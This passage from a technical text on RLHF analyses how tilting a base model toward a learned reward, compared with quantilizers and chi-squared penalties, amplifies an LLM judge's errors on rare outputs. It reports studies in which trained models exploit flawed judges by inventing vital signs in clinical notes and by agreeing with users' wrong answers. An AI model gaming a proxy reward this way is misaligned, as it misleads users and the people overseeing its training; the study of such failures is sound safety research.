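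The scale also varies between prompts. If all the replies to a factual question score within 0.2 of one another, tilting with β = 5 can multiply the probability of any reply by at most about 2.7. If the replies to a personal question range over 4 points, the range ceiling is about 485 million, and M can be large. A quantilizer with a fixed q gives the same cap for both prompts.

The effect of an error in the score also depends on its size relative to 1/β. Suppose a learned score is never off by more than ε. The error changes exp(β r(x)) and Z by a factor of at most exp(βε) each, so the probability of any output is off by a factor of at most exp(2βε). With β = 5, this bound is 2.7 for ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 for ε = 1.

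Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this to warn against any fixed β in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*. They train robot policies by starting from one that imitates demonstrations and tilting it toward actions that a learned critic rates highly. They bound the misplaced probability by ½(exp(2βε) − 1), which they describe as an exponential amplification of the critic's errors. That description is a little strong, since the misplaced probability can't exceed 1 and the formula passes 1 once βε is about 0.55. But the concern is reasonable, because a β low enough to limit the harm from a bad critic makes little use of a good one.

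On a simulated task with a can, the success rates of two earlier methods with a fixed β fell from above 80% to nearly zero. The new method remained stable because it adjusts the tilting strength during training to keep the KL divergence within a budget. Across 50 other tasks, it succeeded 68% of the time when training on fixed data, against 46% for the best alternative. The training loss exceeded 10²⁰ during the collapse, so the result is at least as much evidence about unstable training as about tilted distributions. The new method also limits KL divergence rather than M, so M can still grow.

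### One glitch in a million

Suppose scores are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, except that a glitch gives a score of 3 to one faulty output with a base probability of one in a million. At β = 5, its weight exp(15) is about 3.27 million, so it adds 3.27 to the normalizer, which was 29.5. The faulty output now makes up about 10% of samples. A quantilizer with q = 0.2, which had almost the same worst-case ratio before the glitch, returns it five times in a million.

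M increases from 5 to about 100,000, even though the probability of every other output falls by only a tenth. The KL divergence increases only modestly, from 0.65 to 1.64.

The result is very sensitive to how wrong the score is:

| Score of the glitch | Share of tilted samples, β = 5 | Share of quantilizer samples, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top of the normal range) | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.0005% |
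| 3 | 10% | 0.0005% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.0005% |

The first row also shows a simple fix. If the developer caps all scores at 1, the glitch ties with the best ordinary outputs, M returns to 5.03, and the tilt is again as safe as the quantilizer. But an exceptional output that merits a score of 3 then gets no extra weight either.

Sampling is unlikely to reveal the problem, because 10,000 draws from the base have only a 1% chance of including the glitch. A developer who takes the highest score in the sample as r_max will estimate M at about 5, when it is really 100,000. A limit that the score can't exceed by construction is safer. If the judge's scale ends at 3, the same 10,000 ordinary samples give an estimate of exp(15)/29.5, or about 111,000, which is slightly too high and therefore errs on the safe side. With a fixed upper limit, the estimate of the effective q is an average of numbers between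 0 and 1, so missing a rare high-scoring output only makes the developer more cautious.

A whole class of rare bad outputs that a judge consistently overrates can do more harm than a glitch (an error on one output), even at lower scores, because the probabilities of the outputs in the class add up.

### What tilting does best

Tilting gives the highest average reward for a given KL divergence, as the quantilizer does for a given M. This follows from the earlier result that the tilted distribution P is the only maximizer of E_Q[r] − (1/β) · KL(Q‖P₀). Any other rule Q whose KL divergence is no larger than P's must have a lower average reward, because otherwise it would do at least as well as P on both terms and would also be a maximizer. The tilted distribution also reaches a given average reward with the smallest KL divergence, which Dymetman proves directly.

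With evenly spread scores the comparison comes out as follows:

| Rule | Average proxy reward | M | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.90 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Tilt with the same M (β = 4.97) | 0.81 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Tilt with the same KL divergence (β = 13.6) | 0.93 | 13.6 | 1.61 |

At the same M, the tilt's average falls short of the maximum of 1 by almost twice as much as the quantilizer's. At the same KL divergence, the tilt's average is slightly higher than the quantilizer's, but its potential harm is 2.7 times as large. For this distribution of scores, that factor approaches e at strong tilts, so the increase in potential harm is modest. With outliers, the factor can be enormous, as in the glitch example.

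The two measures also respond differently to β. Dong and colleagues show that as β increases, the KL divergence grows at a rate of β times the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. The variance of a reward with range R is at most R²/4, so the KL divergence is at most β²R²/8. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting reinforcement learning results from existing models, derives the same bound from Hoeffding's lemma. Halving a small β therefore cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter but only halves ln M. A developer who watches the KL divergence during a mild tilt will see a reassuringly small number while M is still well above 1.

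Whether a KL limit offers any protection of its own depends on what the developer knows about the harm. If the harm always lies between 0 and B, its average can rise by at most B · √(KL/2), a standard inequality that *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) lists among its tools. For example, with β = 5, evenly spread scores and a harm of at most 100 units, a base average harm of 1 gives a bound of 5 from M and 58 from the KL divergence. If the base's average harm is 30, the KL divergence gives a bound of 87, while M gives 151, which is uninformative because the harm cannot exceed 100. The KL divergence is more informative about harms that are already common, but M is far better for rare disasters.

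A user may also care more about the worst output they are likely to see than about the average. Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, study image generators that should return several good pictures for one prompt. They show that if the base distribution gives some probability to outputs below a minimum score, every tilted version of it does too. Discarding the outputs below the minimum and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest, as a quantilizer does, guarantees the minimum with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base.

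They compared a method based on this idea with one that aims for the tilted distribution. At the same level of visual variety, the new method raised the score of the worst of four images by up to 0.43 with one generator and up to 0.70 with another. It also pushes the images apart and replaces weak candidates partway through, so the gain isn't due to the cutoff alone.

### Other ways to reweight the base

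The 1/q bound doesn't depend on the exponential. Give every output a non-negative weight L(x) and sample in proportion to P₀(x) · L(x). The density ratio is L(x)/E₀[L], so the counterpart of q is

q = E₀[L] / max L,

and the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base's. Weights of 1 for the top fraction and 0 for everything else give back the quantilizer's own q (with a partial weight for outputs at the threshold). Weights of exp(β r(x)) give the effective q of a tilt.

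The weights don't have to increase with the score. A developer who distrusts the highest scores could keep only outputs between the 80th and 99th percentiles of the base. Then q is 0.19 and M is 5.3, slightly more than for the plain quantilizer, and the glitch never appears. If scores are evenly spread, the average proxy reward is 0.895 instead of 0.90. The developer could also lower the weight of outputs whose scores are uncertain, and the formula would still give the guarantee. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* describes a 2023 project at the research program AI Safety Camp that began as a search for such variations on the quantilizer.

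Some popular alternatives do worse than tilting. The usual KL penalty averages over the new distribution, but some training methods use the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the base. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the best distribution under that penalty. Its weights are 1/(λ − r(x)), where λ is slightly above the highest score and chosen to make the probabilities sum to one.

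With evenly spread scores and β = 5, this rule has exactly the same average proxy reward as the exponential tilt, 0.807. But its M is 29.5, compared with 5.03 for the tilt, because 1/(λ − r) grows rapidly as r approaches λ. A quantilizer reaches the same average with an M of only 2.6. The forward penalty mainly keeps the new distribution from giving too little probability to outputs that the base produces often, and does little to stop rare outputs from becoming common.

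### The same ratio in learning theory

M also appears in theoretical work on how much data and computation a model needs to learn from rewards, where it is called the *coverage coefficient* or *concentrability*. Suppose a developer fits a score to data from the base model, and the score's squared error is small on average over base samples. Squared error is never negative, so the bound for hidden costs applies to it, and its average under the tilted distribution is at most M times its average under the base model.

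Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, show that this is close to the best possible. They consider learning the best tilted distribution using only a fixed set of data from the base. For a given accuracy, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to M, and no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Their pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from the scores of outputs that appear rarely in the data.

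Without that penalty, existing guarantees rely on the range ceiling. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies a learner that acts on its current estimates as if they were correct. Its guarantee relies on every candidate optimum staying within a bounded ratio of the base, including those that come from wrong estimates. According to Ji and colleagues, this increases the amount of data needed by a factor of exp(β) for rewards between 0 and 1. With evenly spread scores and β = 5, the factor is 148 rather than 5, although the two results also assume different kinds of feedback.

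Kang uses the same upper bound and finds that a simple learner's mistakes about which reply is best become exponentially rarer as data accumulate. The result assumes that the true reward is among the candidate rewards and that the best reply always beats the others by a clear margin. The theorem does not cover harms that the feedback never records.

M also affects computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient as the tilted distribution's largest density ratio over all prompts and replies. They describe it informally as the number of replies one must draw from the base to get a high reward by chance. A learner that explores cleverly can need fewer reward labels than that, but on some problems any algorithm in their framework must query the model about M times, up to the limit of exp(βR).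 A tilt with a weak harm guarantee therefore also takes many queries to reach from the base in the worst case.

For text, these results apply to whole replies. Adding a token to a reply has only one possible outcome, so if a reply's total reward lies between 0 and H, tilting multiplies the probability of any reply by at most exp(βH). Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, points out that this argument fails when an action's consequences depend on chance, as they do for agents in most environments.

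Choosing β from the range ceiling can make the tilt too weak to be useful. The guarantee in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) has an exponential factor that grows with the number of steps. The natural way to control this factor is to weaken the tilt sharply as tasks get longer, but the paper warns that the optimum then approaches the base, which may leave nothing to learn.

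The same happens on a small scale with evenly spread scores. A developer who wants M to be at most 10, and knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1, has to choose β = ln 10, or about 2.3. The true M is then 2.6, and the average proxy reward is 0.68. If the developer instead measures the effective q on base samples, β can go up to 10 under the same limit on M, and the average rises to 0.90. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95 and requires only the ranking of the scores.

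## A judge that overrates rare bad outputs

Expert reviewers are too slow and expensive to score millions of outputs, so developers often prompt a language model to act as the judge and use its scores as the proxy reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a judge that scores almost all of the base model's outputs accurately but greatly overrates a few rare bad ones. In their simplest model, good outputs have a true value of 0 and a score of 0, while bad outputs have a true value of −1 and a score of γ > 0. The base model produces a bad output with probability ε, split evenly among K different bad outputs.

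### One bad output in ten thousand

Tilting multiplies the bad outputs' weight by exp(βγ) and leaves the good outputs' weight at 1 − ε. After normalizing, the share of bad outputs is

ε·e^(βγ) / (1 − ε + ε·e^(βγ)).

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 1, the shares are as follows:

| Rule | Share of bad outputs | Worst-case ratio M |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.01% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |
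| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.027% | 2.7 |
| Tilt, β = 5 | 1.5% | 146 |
| Tilt, β = 10 | 69% | 6,878 |
| Tilt, β = 15 | 99.7% | 9,970 |

Tilting multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(βγ), so rarity gives little protection. If the bad outputs were ten times rarer, raising β by about 2.3/γ would restore their odds.

The hidden cost here is the gap between the judge's score and the true value, which is 2 for a bad output and 0 for a good one. Its base average is 0.0002. At β = 10 it is about 1.4, which is M times as large, the most that the bound allows. The quantilizer's average is 0.002. (Neither rule gains anything in return, since all the good outputs tie. The model isolates the harm.)

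### Why the judge looks accurate

A developer would normally check the judge by comparing its scores with expert labels on outputs from the base model. In this example, an unlimited sample would give an average error of 0.0002 and a mean squared error of 0.0004. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 10% chance of including any bad ones, and if it includes none, the judge's scores match the experts' labels on every output.

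The same check would fail immediately on the tilted model's outputs. At β = 10, about two in three outputs are bad, and the mean squared error is 2.75. But by then the developer has already paid for the training run.

One way to fix this problem is to correct the judge before optimization, using labels on better-chosen outputs. The other is to leave the judge unchanged and replace the KL penalty with one that prevents rare outputs from becoming common.

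### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a developer who can afford n expert labels. The developer draws n outputs from some labeling distribution ρ, has experts label them, uses the labels to turn the judge's score into a corrected score r, and tilts the base model by r. Write h for the true value. The *regret* is how far the result falls short of the model tilted by h itself, when both are measured by average true value minus the KL penalty. The paper proves that

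regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

The last factor is the variance of the judge's remaining error on outputs from ρ. The factor C is the largest density ratio, measured against ρ instead of the base, that any output reaches as the score moves in a straight line from r to h.

The proof moves the score in a straight line from r to h, so the score at stage t is (1 − t)·r + t·h. Differentiating ln Z twice shows that the regret equals β times the integral from 0 to 1 of (1 − t) · Var_t(h − r), where Var_t is the variance under the model tilted by the stage-t score. This variance is at most the average squared distance of h − r from any fixed number, including the mean of h − r under ρ. Squared distances are never negative, so the inequality for hidden costs applies, and Var_t is at most C times the variance under ρ. The integral of (1 − t) from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives the factor of ½ in the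 bound.

In the example with β = 10 and an uncorrected judge, if ρ is the base distribution, the remaining error is only 0.0004, but C is 6,878, so the bound is about 13.8. If ρ instead draws good and bad outputs equally often, C is at most 2 and the error is 1, so the bound is about 10. Both bounds are loose, since the actual regret is 1.26. The second distribution helps because half its labels fall on the judge's mistakes, so labeling can reduce the error, which is now the large factor.

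A developer doesn't know in advance which outputs are bad, and so can't compute C. The paper therefore considers a class of rewards, any of which might be the true one. For each output, it finds the highest probability the output gets when the base is tilted by any reward in the class. Scaling these maxima to sum to one gives the *envelope* distribution. By a 1987 theorem of Yuri Shtarkov, the envelope has the smallest worst-case ratio over the class. For any distribution ρ, the worst-case ratio is the largest value of (maximum for x)/ρ(x) over outputs x. This can't be below the ρ-average of the same quantity, which is the sum of the maxima. The envelope's worst-case ratio equals that sum.

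The class in the paper contains the judge's score plus any correction whose variance and range stay within set limits. The envelope then depends only on the probabilities p of the model optimized against the original judge. Before scaling, an output gets

p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(−βσ)),

where σ is the largest correction that the class allows for that output. With βσ = 5, an output with p = 0.5 gets 0.99 and one with p = 0.01 gets 0.60. The first was fifty times likelier, and now it is less than twice as likely. The envelope thus starts from the judge-optimized model, where the judge's favorites are common, and spreads probability toward the outputs that this model rarely produces.

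To draw from the envelope, one samples from the judge-optimized model and discards some of its more probable outputs. This becomes impractical when β times the allowed range is large. One small simulation would have needed about 240,000 draws to keep one. Training a model on a suitable bonus reward avoids the problem in small test cases, but nobody has shown that this works at scale for language models.

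### How many labels it takes

If each label corrects the judge only on the output labeled, repairing the judge is a coupon-collector problem, in which the developer must draw each of the K bad outputs at least once. The paper proves that, up to constant factors, this takes K·log K draws from the envelope and (K/ε)·log K from the base model, and that no labeling distribution reduces the number below K·log K.

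For K = 100, ε = 10⁻⁴, γ = 1 and β = 10, the theorem's formulas imply at 95% confidence that about 1,540 envelope labels are enough to find all the bad outputs. After that, about five in a billion of the tilted model's outputs are bad. With the same settings but 700,000 labels on base samples instead, at least 21% of its outputs are still bad.

The theorem is too pessimistic about judges that can generalize. An expert who marks one invented blood pressure reading can rewrite the judge's instructions to penalize all invented readings. But the theorem is too optimistic in assuming only one good output. The envelope also raises the probability of rare harmless outputs, because nothing distinguishes them from bad ones until someone labels them. In simulations with four bad outputs, the number of labels needed to remove 90% of the regret rose from 16 to 64 as the number of good outputs rose from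 1 to 13. Free-form text has far more rare harmless outputs than these simulations.

### Invented vital signs

In the first experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' visits. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scores how completely each note covers nine elements, such as the patient's history and vital signs. In one visit the doctor says only that the vital signs look normal, but the note lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a pulse of 72 and other exact readings. The judge gives this note 18 out of 18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which stands in for the expert, gives it 0.5 out of 1 and counts six invented values.

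For each labeling distribution, the researchers drew eight notes, had the stand-in expert label them, and asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite the judge's instructions based on the disagreements. They then trained the note-writer against each corrected judge with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. These are the averages over three runs after 128 training updates:

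| Note-writer | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (stand-in expert) | Completeness (original judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.830 |
| Judge corrected on base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 | 0.875 |
| Judge corrected on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 | 0.852 |

The quality gap between the two trained models is 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The envelope kept training from making the notes worse, but it hardly improved them, since 0.658 is well within the margin of error of 0.651.

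The rewritten instructions only partly fit the explanation that base samples miss the problem. In the run whose instructions the paper prints, the version based on base samples also warns against inventing readings, but it only lowers the score for them, while the envelope version gives zero for any invented set of numbers. The base samples in that run had shown the type of error, but apparently not how much it mattered.

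The envelope may not be necessary either, because labeling notes from the judge-optimized model without reweighting worked at least as well. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the labels came from base samples, compared with 4 for the envelope and 1 for the judge-optimized model. The last two methods had 17 of their 24 labeled notes in common. The main lesson for developers is therefore to label what the optimized model produces, as teams already do when they retrain a reward model between rounds of RLHF.

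Reweighting matters when the judge overrates different outputs by different amounts. In a simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the first output's 3-point lead over the second multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the base by about 400. Labels from the judge-optimized model therefore correct the first error and almost never reach the others. The envelope reached all four errors. Repeating the cycle might find the errors one at a time, but each round would require another training run.

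The regret bound is not very informative about the clinical experiment. The researchers chose the allowed range of corrections to make sampling convenient. It was wide enough to admit every possible score between 0 and 1, so the paper's main assumption, that the true value lies near the judge's score, holds automatically. But with a range that wide, C could be in the hundreds of millions by the paper's formulas. The theory motivated the method, and the evidence that it works comes from the notes.

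### Agreeing with a wrong guess

The second experiment is closer to the stylized model. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answers trivia questions after the user suggests a wrong answer. It can choose only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could compute the tilted distribution exactly instead of training a model. They told the judge to reward agreement with the user, so the experiment tests the choice of labels and doesn't show how sycophantic ordinary judges are.

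The untilted model is wrong 3.1% of the time. If the judge overrated every wrong answer by the same margin, the formula at the start of this section would give the error rate at every β. A margin of 0.75 fits well:

| β | Formula, γ = 0.75 | Error with the original judge | After 64 labels on base samples | After 64 labels on envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
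| 2 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 92.8% | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

At β = 4, 256 labels on envelope samples cut the error rate to 2.1%, below that of the untilted model. The same number of labels on base samples left it above 33%, because 97% of them only confirmed correct answers. Labels on samples from the judge-optimized model brought it to 4.8%. Labeling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base, a ratio close to the 1/ε that the theorem predicts.

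Any repair based on labels requires reviewers who can recognize the harm. A reviewer with the transcript can spot an invented pulse. But if a reply causes harm months later, or in a way that reviewers also like, the labels will contain the same mistake as the judge's scores.

### A penalty that grows with the density ratio

A penalty can limit harms that no reviewer recognizes, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and argues for improving the reward instead. The KL penalty is also a weak hedge against rare outputs, since it penalizes only the logarithm of the density ratio.

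Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace it with the *chi-squared divergence*. Write d(x) for the density ratio. The divergence is half the base average of (d(x) − 1)², and with a penalty weight of w the objective is

E₀[d(x)·r(x)] − (w/2)·E₀[(d(x) − 1)²].

Moving a little probability onto output x raises this objective at a rate of r(x) − w·(d(x) − 1). At the optimum, the rate must equal some constant λ for every output that keeps any probability, since otherwise moving probability from one output to another would help. Solving for d gives

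d(x) = 1 + (r(x) − λ)/w,

or zero where this is negative. The density ratio is therefore a straight line in the reward. The constant λ makes d average to one under the base. If no output falls to zero, λ is the base's mean reward, and if some do, λ is higher. With a reward range of R, this gives

M ≤ 1 + (r_max − mean reward)/w ≤ 1 + R/w.

With a KL penalty of the same weight, the ceiling is exp(R/w). At w = 0.1 and R = 1, the ceiling is 11 for the chi-squared penalty and about 22,000 for the KL penalty. In the example with ε = 10⁻⁴, the chi-squared optimum returns a bad output 0.11% of the time, compared with 69% for the tilt with the same weight.

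This comparison flatters the chi-squared penalty, because the same weight restrains the model much more under one penalty than under the other. A fairer test gives every rule the same worst-case ratio before the bad outputs appear. Suppose the scores of good outputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and tune each rule to M = 5. Then add bad outputs with a total base probability of 10⁻⁴ and a score of 2:

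| Rule | Average proxy reward before | Share of bad outputs after | M after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.05% | 5 |
| Chi-squared penalty, w = 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.17% | 17 |
| Tilt, β = 4.97 | 0.81 | 6.7% | 672 |

The chi-squared rule lies between the other two, much closer to the quantilizer, but extreme scores still affect it. If the judge gives the bad outputs a score of 10, their share rises to 1.2% under the chi-squared rule and stays at 0.05% under the quantilizer, while the tilt returns almost only bad outputs. The ceiling of 1 + R/w protects a developer only if R covers the judge's worst mistakes.

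A developer might still prefer exponentially tilted sampling to the quantilizer, because it accounts for how much better one output is than another and ordinary gradient training can optimize it.

### Why the method mixes two penalties

DPO trains a model on people's choices between pairs of replies, without first fitting a separate reward model. This works because, under a KL penalty, a reply's reward equals w times the logarithm of its density ratio, plus a constant. The model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every reply, and training adjusts those probabilities until the implied rewards fit the choices.

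A pure chi-squared penalty breaks this link. It can cut a poor reply and a terrible one both to a probability of zero, and then nothing in the probabilities shows which was worse. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty back. Under the sum of the two penalties, the optimum satisfies

d(x) + ln d(x) = (r(x) − λ)/w.

The logarithm falls without limit as d approaches zero, so every reply keeps some probability. For large ratios the linear term dominates, and d still can't exceed 1 + R/w. To prove this bound, average both sides over the base. The average of d is 1 and the average of ln d is at most 0, so λ is at least the mean reward minus w. For the highest-scoring reply, d + ln d is then at most 1 + (r_max − mean reward)/w. That reply's d is at least 1, so ln d isn't negative and d has the same upper bound.

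The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing ln d with d + ln d. The KL penalty can have any positive weight without weakening the theoretical guarantee. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) derives a variant of its own method from the same sum of penalties, for data in which people also rate the replies.

### What the χPO guarantee covers

Coverage, defined in an earlier section as the average density ratio under the new distribution, equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the judge's average error on the new model's outputs is at most the square root of the product of coverage and the judge's mean squared error on base outputs. In the example at β = 10, the tilted model's coverage is about 4,730 and the mean squared error is 0.0004, so the bound is 1.4, which matches the actual average error. A chi-squared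 penalty therefore penalizes high coverage, which is what can turn a small error on base outputs into a large one on the new model's outputs.

Huang and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for learning from n comparisons between replies drawn from the base model. With a well-chosen w, χPO's average true reward falls short of any alternative model's by at most a constant times

√(coverage of the alternative / n),

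with further factors for the range of the rewards and the number of candidate models. The result is about as good as any model whose typical replies appear often enough in the data. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered model it might have chosen.

A small example from the paper shows the difference. A safe reply has a base probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Two other replies have a base probability of 1/(2n) each. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The data may well include neither, and the learner may then guess wrong. With n = 10,000 and w = 0.05, the KL optimum then returns the worthless reply 69% of the time, and the mixed penalty returns it about 0.05% of the time. The 69% matches the stylized model because in both cases the bad reply is 10,000 times rarer than the safe one and βγ is 10. Raising the KL weight prevents the mistake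 but also keeps the model from favoring good replies, and in an extended version of the example no KL weight does well.

The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the standard preference model and that some candidate model can represent the optimum. It includes a factor of e^(2R), which is nearly 3,000 when rewards range over 4 points, and the ideal w depends on unknown quantities. The paper proves that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

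The guarantee also assumes that the preferences are correct and that the problem is too little data. If people consistently prefer being told that they are right, more comparisons will make χPO fit the wrong reward more closely. The cap on the density ratio still holds, so the expected hidden cost is at most 1 + R/w times the base's.

### Summaries under light and heavy training

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing online posts, using Pythia-1b, a model with about one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's summary beat a reference summary on 512 posts. The win rates are averages over three runs:

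| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting (the top row), the methods are about equal. χPO better tolerates a weight that is too small or training that goes on too long, which helps a developer who can't measure true quality during training. But its best result is less than a point above DPO's.

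The experiment is weaker evidence for the linear ceiling. Large density ratios made training unstable, so the researchers tried several versions of the penalty and tuned two extra settings for χPO. Based on the settings they list, most reported runs appear to have used a divergence between KL and chi-squared. Under that divergence, the largest density ratio can grow with roughly the fourth power of R/w. When w is small, this is far below exp(R/w) but far above 1 + R/w.

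The chi-squared penalty has not replaced the KL penalty in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF systems still use KL as of 2026, and that many other penalties have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next. Chi-squared penalties can also be used without any training to choose among sampled replies, which the section on best-of-n covers.

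## Unbounded rewards with light tails

Many reward models have no maximum score. Developers typically build them by replacing the final layer of a language model with a linear layer that outputs a single number, and nothing limits that number. For this reason, Mroueh (2024) calls it unrealistic to assume that rewards are bounded in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

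If scores have no upper limit under the base distribution, M is infinite for every β above zero. The density ratio of output x is exp(β r(x))/Z, which exceeds a given N when the score r(x) exceeds ln(N·Z)/β, and the base distribution produces such outputs with positive probability for every N. The effective q is therefore zero, and no single finite factor bounds the growth of all hidden costs.

A chatbot with a length limit can write only finitely many replies, so M is finite. But for long replies, the ceiling of 1/P₀(best outputs) is too large to be useful. If the best reply has 100 words and the base gives each word a probability of one in ten, the ceiling is 10¹⁰⁰.

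If the reward is unbounded, the effect of tilting on rare outputs depends on how quickly high scores become rare. A reward is *light-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls at least exponentially fast in t. Such a reward has a tilted distribution for small enough β, while a reward with a heavier tail has none for any β > 0.

### A normal reward

Suppose the base's scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Completing the square gives

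exp(−r²/2) · exp(βr) = exp(β²/2) · exp(−(r − β)²/2).

So Z = exp(β²/2), and tilting moves the bell curve to the right by β without changing its shape. The log density ratio is βr − β²/2, and its average under the tilted distribution is the KL divergence, β²/2. At β = 2, the average score and the KL divergence are both 2.

A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 2 has q = e⁻² = 0.135 and makes no event more than 7.4 times likelier. The tilt does much more to the events at the top:

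| Event | Base probability | Tilted probability, β = 2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 37% | 37 |
| Score above 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 138 |
| Score above 4.75 | 1 in a million | 0.3% | 2,950 |
| Score above 6.00 | 1 in a billion | 0.003% | 32,000 |

The quantilizer's average score is only 1.61, so this comparison slightly favors the quantilizer. A quantilizer with an average score of 2 needs q = 0.058, which allows a factor of 17.

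The factor in the last column has no upper bound, but it grows more slowly than the events become rare. An event that occurs once in a billion samples from the base distribution still occurs only about once in 31,000 samples from the tilted one. If the outputs that the reward model overrates are that rare, a developer might accept the risk.

As with the one-in-a-million glitch, we can't tell from base samples how large the ratios get. Estimating M from the highest score typically gives about 280 with 10,000 samples and about 2,100 with a million. Capping the scores at 3, with the same β, limits M to about 60 and lowers the average of the original scores only from 2 to 1.84.

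### An exponential reward

Now suppose the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the slowest decline that still counts as light-tailed. Tilting multiplies the density e⁻ʳ by e^(βr), which leaves another exponential distribution with the slower rate 1 − β. The normalizer is 1/(1 − β). If the event "score above t" has base probability p, its tilted probability is

e^(−(1−β)t) = p^(1−β).

| β | Average score | KL divergence | Probability of a one-in-a-million event |
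|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.05 | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.61 | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.70 | 25% |

At β = 1 the weights grow exactly as fast as the probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite and the tilted distribution does not exist. At β = 0.5, tilting already makes a one-in-a-million event 1,000 times likelier and a one-in-a-trillion event a million times likelier. A quantilizer with the same average score of 2 has q = 0.37 and makes no event more than about 2.7 times likelier.

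A hidden harm that grows with the score can then have an infinite average under the tilt. Suppose the harm is c = exp(0.6r), which has a base average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Under the tilt with β = 0.5, the density decays exponentially at a rate of 0.5 while the harm grows at a rate of 0.6, so the average harm is infinite. The quantilizer with q = 0.37 has an average harm of 4.6, below its guaranteed limit of 6.8.

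Real harms have some limit, but it may be too high to give a useful bound on the tilted average. If the harm can't exceed a million units, its tilted average is about 55. If it can't exceed a trillion, the tilted average is about 595. The base average is 2.5 in both cases, so a developer who knows only that average can't tell which case applies.

### What a KL limit says about a rare event

Tilting does keep the KL divergence finite in both examples, and a finite KL divergence gives a weaker kind of guarantee. The first section's proof that tilting maximizes the KL-penalized objective works for any function f of the output in place of βr, and it gives

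E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + ln E₀[exp(f)].

This is the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*, which Dymetman presents as part of the Gibbs variational principle. It holds for every rule P, tilted or not, as long as the right-hand side is finite.

To bound the probability of an event A, let f equal ln(1 + 1/P₀(A)) on A and zero elsewhere. The base average of exp(f) is then exactly 2, and so

P(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1 + 1/P₀(A)) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/P₀(A)).

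*Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026), a text on the physics of many interacting particles, gives the first of these bounds. For the normal reward at β = 2 and an event with a one-in-a-million probability before tilting, the second bound limits the probability after tilting to 2.69/13.8, or 19.5%, while the true figure is 0.3%.

Most of this gap comes from relying on the KL divergence alone. A rule that raises the event's probability to 17.9% and shrinks everything else in proportion also has a KL divergence of 2, so no bound based only on the KL divergence could go below 17.9%. Making the event rarer lowers the ceiling very little, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the event's probability. For a one-in-a-trillion event, the ceiling is still 9.7%, while the quantilizer's is 7.4 in a trillion.

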